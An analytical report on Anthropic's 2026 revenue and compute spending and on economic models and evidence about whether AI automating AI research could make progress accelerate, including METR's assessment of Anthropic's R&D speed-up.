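In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Compute spending was 55% of revenue, down from 201%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. So investors covered half of the compute bill in early 2025, and customers covered all of it a year later. Most of the compute didn't serve those customers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how that part was divided, but Tom's Hardware estimated it.

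| Item | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Anthropic |
| Compute and infrastructure, first half | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| of which serving paying customers | $2.4 billion | Anthropic |
| of which free access to Claude | At most $0.6 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| of which training, research and internal use | At least $5.9 billion | Tom's Hardware |
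| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Compute and infrastructure, third quarter | About $10 billion | Anthropic |
| Future spending commitments | $895.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Average yearly cost of the five largest compute deals | $103 billion | Tom's Hardware |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% the quarter before, and its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand had outgrown what it had booked. It therefore bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70.

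The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion comes mostly from an accounting rule under which convertible notes count as a bigger liability when the company's value rises.

### Orders that run ahead of revenue

Anthropic has used very little of its investors' money. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its total revenue up to then was about $21 billion, so customers had paid for roughly two thirds of all its spending.

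Anthropic then raised more money in November, when it closed a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including some sold by its founders (Anthropic, 2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) put the company's net proceeds at $104.8 billion, including a separate $26 billion investment by seven technology companies. The banks later bought the extra shares they had an option on, which brings the total to about $117 billion.

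Anthropic wanted more cash, despite having so much unspent, because of its commitments. More than $70 billion falls due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with about as much again due by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September. The new money brings that to roughly $249 billion, a little over half of what it owes by 2030, and the rest has to come from later revenue or investors.

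Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that the $895 billion excludes $125–150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount. Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027, but most of its other large contracts don't allow this.

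Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Google and Nvidia invested $10 billion each in November, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC invested smaller amounts. Part of that money will come back to them as orders for chips and cloud services, so their investment is weaker evidence of the loop's prospects than money from investors who aren't suppliers. But the suppliers' money makes up less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised that month.

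OpenAI spends more on compute than Anthropic and earns less. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months and would reach $29 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion and was more than 50% above OpenAI's. OpenAI's was therefore at most about $43 billion, less than its compute budget for the year, so it depends much more than Anthropic on investors to fund the loop.

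Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can keep expanding their compute for a while even if their models earn little, because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and make money from other businesses.

### What research costs while customers wait

In its filing, Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it has. Like OpenAI, it therefore gives up sales when it uses chips for research. This matters most for improvement cycles that need only inference, such as agents rewriting a scaffold. These cycles look cheap in the accounts, but they run the same models on the same chips that serve paying customers.

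Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of that cost. In the first half of 2026, the company made $16.3 billion in sales and spent $2.4 billion serving its models, so each dollar of serving brought in about $6.80. At that average, it would lose $6.8 million in sales by moving $1 million of compute from customers to research agents. It might save up to $1.3 million in partner fees and marketing, which would leave a cost of about $5.5 million.

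The true figure is probably lower, partly because the customers Anthropic can't serve may be worth less than its average customer. A company can also sometimes rent more chips instead of turning customers away, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Using a chip for research then costs as much as renting a replacement, which is expensive but well below the value of the lost sales. The company loses the full value of those sales only when nobody has spare chips to rent.

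Anthropic uses about two thirds of its compute for research. It must expect better models to bring in more revenue than the sales it gives up, and that was a good bet in the year up to June.

### How money can make up for weak software returns

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when loops like this one accelerate. In its model, progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these loops together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

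Their general condition is

ρ(*M*) > 1.

*M* is a matrix, or table of numbers, with a row and a column for each quantity that accumulates, such as algorithms, training compute and data. Each entry gives the percentage by which one of these accumulates faster when the company has 1% more of another. ρ(*M*), the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, measures the combined strength of all the loops.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a sum for AI. In shorter notation than theirs, progress accelerates if

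*S* + *y*(*T* + *R*) > 1.

*S* is the strength of the software loop, which would have to exceed 1 by itself if the stock of chips were fixed. The other term is the money loop. A 1% rise in capability raises revenue by *y*%. An extra 1% of training compute and data raises capability by *T*%. An extra 1% of compute for experiments and AI researchers eventually raises capability by *R*%, through better algorithms.

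Suppose *S* is 0.6, *T* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.4. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down because *S* is less than 1. If *y* is 0.5, the money loop adds 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.45, and the total of 1.05 is just enough for progress to accelerate. The minimum *y* for acceleration would be about 0.78 with a weaker software loop (*S* = 0.3) and about 0.11 with a stronger one (*S* = 0.9).

In principle, if *y* × *T* were above 1, the money loop would accelerate progress even if AI never improved any algorithms, because the company could keep buying larger training runs.

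Nobody knows the real values. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities to estimate than for the software loop, and they leave the money loop out of their calculations, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The formula also assumes that 1% more revenue pays for 1% more new compute. This is reasonable for one company that can outbid its rivals, but much less so for the whole industry, because if every company bids for the same chips, prices rise and the extra money buys less. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute suggests this is already happening to some extent.

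Over a longer period, higher prices give manufacturers a reason to design better chips and build more fabs. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration on its own, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for more chip production. If these judgements are roughly right, the loops that need the most money are also the most likely to sustain acceleration.

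### Why the money loop is slower

Each round of this loop requires sales to customers, deliveries from suppliers and construction. If a company took six months to make the sales, waited 15 months for the compute it ordered, and trained a model for three months, one round would take two years. The software loop can complete many rounds in that time.

Companies avoid this wait when they can by ordering compute based on forecasts, with investors paying for it before the revenue exists. Anthropic's 2026 compute came largely from orders placed in 2025, when its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. Outside funding can remove the wait for revenue, but not the lead times for chips and power. It also adds risk, because a company that forecasts too much demand still has to pay for most of what it ordered.

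In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson's three-doubling example for software alone takes 5 to 16 months, but the two models differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of money.

### What could weaken the loop

Investors could lose patience, but they hadn't by November. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the planned $70 to $78 and rose 17% on the first day, even though the Nasdaq stock index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Lenders seem more cautious, since Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade.

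The greater danger is probably slower revenue growth. The newsletter Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue to recoup its commitments, and suggests that demand for products such as Claude Code may be nearing saturation. October's figures don't look like saturation. Annualised revenue rose by $10 billion that month to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), about the same pace as in the third quarter. However, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth.

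How soon Anthropic's revenue could support its compute contracts depends heavily on how fast it grows. If compute stayed at 55% of revenue, the $103 billion a year for its five largest deals would require $187 billion of revenue, 2.3 times the October rate. Anthropic would reach that in about seven months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. At 18% a quarter, the rate at which OpenAI's sales were growing in August, it would need 15 months, and at 10% a quarter, it would need more than two years.

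The size of the economy limits how far AI revenue can grow. World GDP was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would exceed that in less than five years, so its growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

If revenue or investment slows, compute growth will slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what that would do to AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at steady exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute drives progress twice over, by allowing larger training runs and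 by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. It follows that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, so it would then double every 14.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that can complete a month-long task 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that can do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implied. The more demanding milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved after five doublings, a milestone six doublings away would come seven months late, and one twelve doublings away about four years late.

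These dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, so the size of the delay is more useful than the years. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplied the horizon by a fairly constant factor, with some levelling off at the top, though they call the evidence limited.

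The forecast also can't show whether software alone could sustain progress, because its model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. More capable AI researchers therefore contribute nothing, which amounts to setting *S* to zero. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version that includes human researchers, in which a growing workforce offsets part of a compute slowdown. AI researchers could do the same, though they also need chips to run on.

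## Whether the loop speeds up or dies down

AI researchers can sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips as long as better software adds research capacity faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. A company that cuts the cost of an improvement cycle by 90% can run many more cycles, but progress will still slow if each improvement makes the next one much harder.

### The condition for speeding up

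Most forecasts of this kind adapt a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets out the version for AI, which starts from

*Ȧ* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β).

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* is its rate of increase. *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

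If AI systems do all the research on a stock of compute *C*, then *L* = *CA*, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

*Ȧ*/*A* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(λ − β).

The ratio *r* = λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. As *A* rises, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

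The table shows what this means when λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month.

| Returns to research (*r*) | β | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 23 months | 75 months | 36 times the start |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 month | 10 months | 4,096 times |
| 1.2 | 0.42 | 18 days | 7.8 months | About 680,000 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 days | 5.2 months | Infinite after 6.3 months |

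When returns are below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. In the first row, efficiency grows 36-fold in the first year and another 3.4-fold in the second.

Compute appears in the growth rate only as *C*^λ. If a company doubles its compute, progress in every row starts 1.4 times as fast, but the company stays in the same row. Cheaper cycles work the same way. They affect how fast the loop starts, while *r* determines whether it then speeds up. (This assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't hold the researchers back, which is the subject of the dispute over compute bottlenecks.)

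In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) treat *r* as the core parameter of the debate but warn of problems in applying the model to AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects estimates of *r*.

| What the researchers measured | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
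| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Two of the three ranges include 1, so past data can't settle the question. Ord adds that even a precise measurement wouldn't settle it, because *r* can change as software improves, and a loop may therefore weaken or strengthen over time. Progress could also be disruptive without speeding up forever. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

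### How strong the loop is today

The formula above applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms is greater than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms.

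This product is the strength of the software loop, written as *S* in the sum for AI revenue. In Ord's version, the second and third terms multiply to exactly 1 because doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce.

The estimate for the first term assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so returns are ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

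The third term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by some factor raises the score as much as multiplying compute by the same factor.

The second term is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be to keep the loop from dying down. With returns of 1 and a capability term of 6.5, each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

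They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is a little over half of what the loop needs to speed up. Reaching that threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

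Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models. If the fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3% per point, which is a fifth of the threshold.

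The threshold is also uncertain, and the table shows how it changes with other estimates of algorithmic progress listed in the same source, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (pretraining at large scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (pretraining, the figure they use) | 1 | 15% |
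| 3.5× (all software) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× (all software) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the fastest estimate, a 9% gain would already be enough. But that combines the highest figure for algorithmic progress with a productivity gain that is probably exaggerated. Companies have also increased their use of AI agents very quickly, so research inputs may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the returns.

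### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely helping researchers to doing much of their coding. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also note that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

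The amount that companies spend on AI researchers matters as well. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input that takes 10% of the budget accounts for about 10% of the effect on output. Better AI therefore does little for research while agents take up only a small part of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues express this as

gain in research effort = γ × *S*_K,

where *S*_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The other factor, γ, measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference suggests that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3.

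Roughly, with γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. No AI company publishes this share. OpenAI says that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it doesn't give the starting point, so outsiders can't tell how close the fraction is to half. The estimate of γ also dates from 2023, before reasoning models.

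### How a loop can speed up and then stall

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose training has two components that each account for half the cost, AI can improve only one of them, and the strength of the loop is 2.5 times that component's share of the cost. The strength starts at 1.25, so progress on the component speeds up. But as the component gets cheaper, it makes up less of the remaining cost, and improving it further helps less. Once AI has made the component 1.5 times as efficient, its share has fallen to 40% and the strength of the loop to 1. Progress then stops accelerating, with training as a whole only 1.2 times as efficient as at the start.

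Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low limit on improvement, such as the maximum speed of a kernel, can also cause one. Spurts are most likely in work that takes few resources to check. To outside observers, the early part of a spurt could look just like the start of an explosion.

AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. The loop needs only the skills used in AI research, and many of those involve tasks with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring major results in mathematics and software while progress stayed slow in fields where success is harder to score.

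The lack of new chips could also stall the loop, because the largest algorithmic gains so far have helped most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. A company at that limit would gain nothing from better algorithms until it had more chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to larger scales because they expected compute to keep growing, and with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for other kinds.

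### The odds for each kind of loop

Forethought estimates how likely progress is to accelerate once AI has automated all the work in a loop, and how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

| What AI has automated | Chance of acceleration | Room for effective compute to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
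| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% | 10²³-fold |

These odds are judgements based on estimates of returns. For software, Forethought starts from studies in which doubling research inputs led to between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. For chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Because AI would supply only the thinking and chips are nearing physical limits, Forethought expects a lower figure in future, though probably still above one.

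If robots can build every part of a chip factory and also build more robots, then twice as many robots can produce twice as much, which is a return of 1. Any improvement in the robots' design raises the return above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought notes that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

If the 50% estimate for software and the earlier 65% estimate for chip technology alone were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of the two loops sustains acceleration. Forethought's lower figure of 75% is sensible, because a mistake about how quickly ideas run out would probably affect both estimates. None of these figures account for regulation, war or other human obstacles.

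Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It supposes that training an AI system as capable as a top human expert takes 10²⁹ FLOP, while a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10⁵ times as efficient. Forethought guesses that a further factor of 10⁷ is possible, with very wide uncertainty.

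The limits for hardware depend more on physics. Chips could improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold using all the energy the Sun emits.

If the limit on progress is far off, progress has more time to accelerate, but the loop may stall long before reaching that limit. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and better and more plentiful chips later drive slower growth.

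### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period. Its simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

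Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster software would then improve. They combine small surveys of AI researchers with a simple economic model, which gives a 15-fold speed-up. Since earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy gains, they choose a lower estimate, with a median of 8-fold and a range from 2 to 32.

For the returns to research, they start from a fairly well-measured figure and adjust it five times.

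| Step | Estimate of *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger clusters to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by the time of full automation | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on several rough guesses that nearly cancel out. If the second step had no effect, for instance, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal ratios within that range as equally likely, so their 60% chance that progress initially accelerates follows from the range they chose.

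The chance of making three years of AI progress in one depends at least as much on the starting speed as on returns to research. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software has to make six years of progress in one. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that, and about 60% of the starting speeds they simulate are above six. Returns to research matter more for the larger claim of ten years of progress in one.

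In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software efficiency can grow by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it reaches its limit. They reach the upper part of this range by listing ways AI could learn more efficiently than a person does. They guess, for example, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty and advise readers to take at most one significant figure of the results seriously.

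Their odds also apply only after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR asked in August 2025 whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts had to include the chance that full automation wouldn't happen by then.

### More researchers and better ones

In these models, a gain in efficiency counts as extra research labour, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

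Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An explosion occurs only if both improve quickly.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. The most research that a fixed human staff can do, even with unlimited AI labour, is

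(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what they could do alone. Here *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at 90%, and 130,000 times at 99%.

If only capability improves, the company runs short of AI labour instead. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 9,000 more. It can't do more than 10,000 researchers' worth of work, even if AI learns to do every task, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

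Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The returns for capability are 3.45, excluding the progress that came from more compute. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because inference efficiency has grown at about the same yearly rate as the number of researchers.

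Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for an explosion. Only capability does in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only show how much the published evidence varies. They also leave out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if capability and efficiency both improved fast enough.

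Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A few years of data from AI companies on what it costs to run a model of fixed ability could therefore narrow the debate considerably.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

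Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies and eventually to do research autonomously. But each gain in capability would then speed up research less than the one before and take more compute and money to achieve.

Naam cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own data as evidence that full automation is still some way off. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed without help only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude contributes to or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but completes none of them entirely on its own.

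Naam's figure looks far from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which puts the loop at a little over half the necessary strength. The fourfold productivity gain could explain much of the difference. If that gain applies only to the third of research costs that goes to salaries, as in the earlier calculation, the loop is about 5 times too weak. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the loop is between about 3.5 and 7 times too weak.

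A good reply to Naam is that the loop's strength today is weak evidence of its strength once AI does most of the research. The companies' data are also changing quickly. OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours between March and October. The loop also doesn't need agents that work alone, since a model that makes people more productive strengthens it too.

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that METR has since found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were before October 2025. That weakens Naam's case, but the doubling might be a one-time increase caused by the arrival of useful agents, so it doesn't by itself show that returns are above 1.

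In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. In the growth model, this would make λ very small for difficult research, which would lower returns. Naam admits that the experimental evidence is limited. The argument is strongest for copies of today's models, since a loop that also made each agent more capable wouldn't have to rely on adding more agents.

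Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. These findings make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. All the models in this debate already assume that ideas get harder to find, and progress can still accelerate if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

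Smith also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research similarly rewards persistence and has many easy gains left to find. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress, but easy gains would also produce a temporary growth spurt, and checking a mathematical proof takes far fewer resources than checking a new pretraining method.

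The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the sceptical view as "lossy self-improvement", in which the loop works but friction uses up part of each gain. In the growth model, the outcome depends heavily on the kind of loss. If friction always wastes 15% of the company's research labour, progress is slower but the condition for acceleration stays the same. If the loss compounds, so that each doubling of efficiency provides only 1.7 times as much useful labour, returns of 1.2 fall to 0.92 and the loop dies down.

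## The pace measured at AI companies in 2026

If friction uses up most of each gain, an AI company could spend more and more on agents without its models improving any faster. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported figures on their own pace, and Anthropic let outsiders measure its pace. The results range from no significant change to a sevenfold speed-up, partly because the measures differ. These companies were also adding chips and staff while their use of agents grew, so a faster pace alone doesn't show which kind of spending produced it.

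### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team didn't fully agree on the estimate.

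Part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let METR include unreleased models. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), increasing from roughly 15 to 29 points a year.

The interval is too narrow, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no speed-up.

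METR also had figures on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and spending on agents, among other things. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the central estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI help, again a subjective estimate. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have risen only to 1.2 without AI.

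If training compute did not drive the speed-up, software has to account for a large gain. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in Epoch AI's industry estimates, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace means growth of 15², or 225-fold, a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 45-fold. That is far above any estimate of past progress, which suggests that the true speed-up is smaller or that some of the rise in AECI comes from training aimed at the kind of task in the index.

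In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the related objection that a program can check the answers to such benchmark tasks, and that reinforcement learning improves exactly that kind of performance. METR also lists AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the speed-up, but notes that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

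More compute could still have helped in other ways. Anthropic's securities filing implies that the company spent about 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, including compute for customers as well as research. Some of that spending paid for experiments, and the AI assistance also needed compute. A doubled pace therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed the 15% threshold for sustaining itself, because the inputs from outside the loop were growing too.

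METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether from algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. This is some of the most direct evidence on the compute dispute, but METR's view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

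Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

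### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Epoch AI finds that the industry's best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that this speed-up was mainly at OpenAI and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Nobody credited the first speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough then. The second might also have come from a new kind of training run, large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than from coding agents.

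OpenAI's earlier scores support this. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. OpenAI released them 11 months apart, in May 2024 and April 2025, so its scores rose by 24 points a year. That isn't far below Anthropic's present 29, and OpenAI managed it with little help from agents. (Two models make a rough trend, and a different pair would give a different rate.)

METR accepts part of this argument, saying that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Its claim that AI explains most of the speed-up applies to October 2026, after much better agents had arrived, and is based partly on evidence it can't publish. Reasoning training also can't keep growing quickly once it takes up a large part of the training budget. If Anthropic's pace stays this high through 2027, catching up will be a much weaker explanation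 for it.

A larger model could account for another part of the increase. dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone doesn't fit, so something besides model size must have changed.

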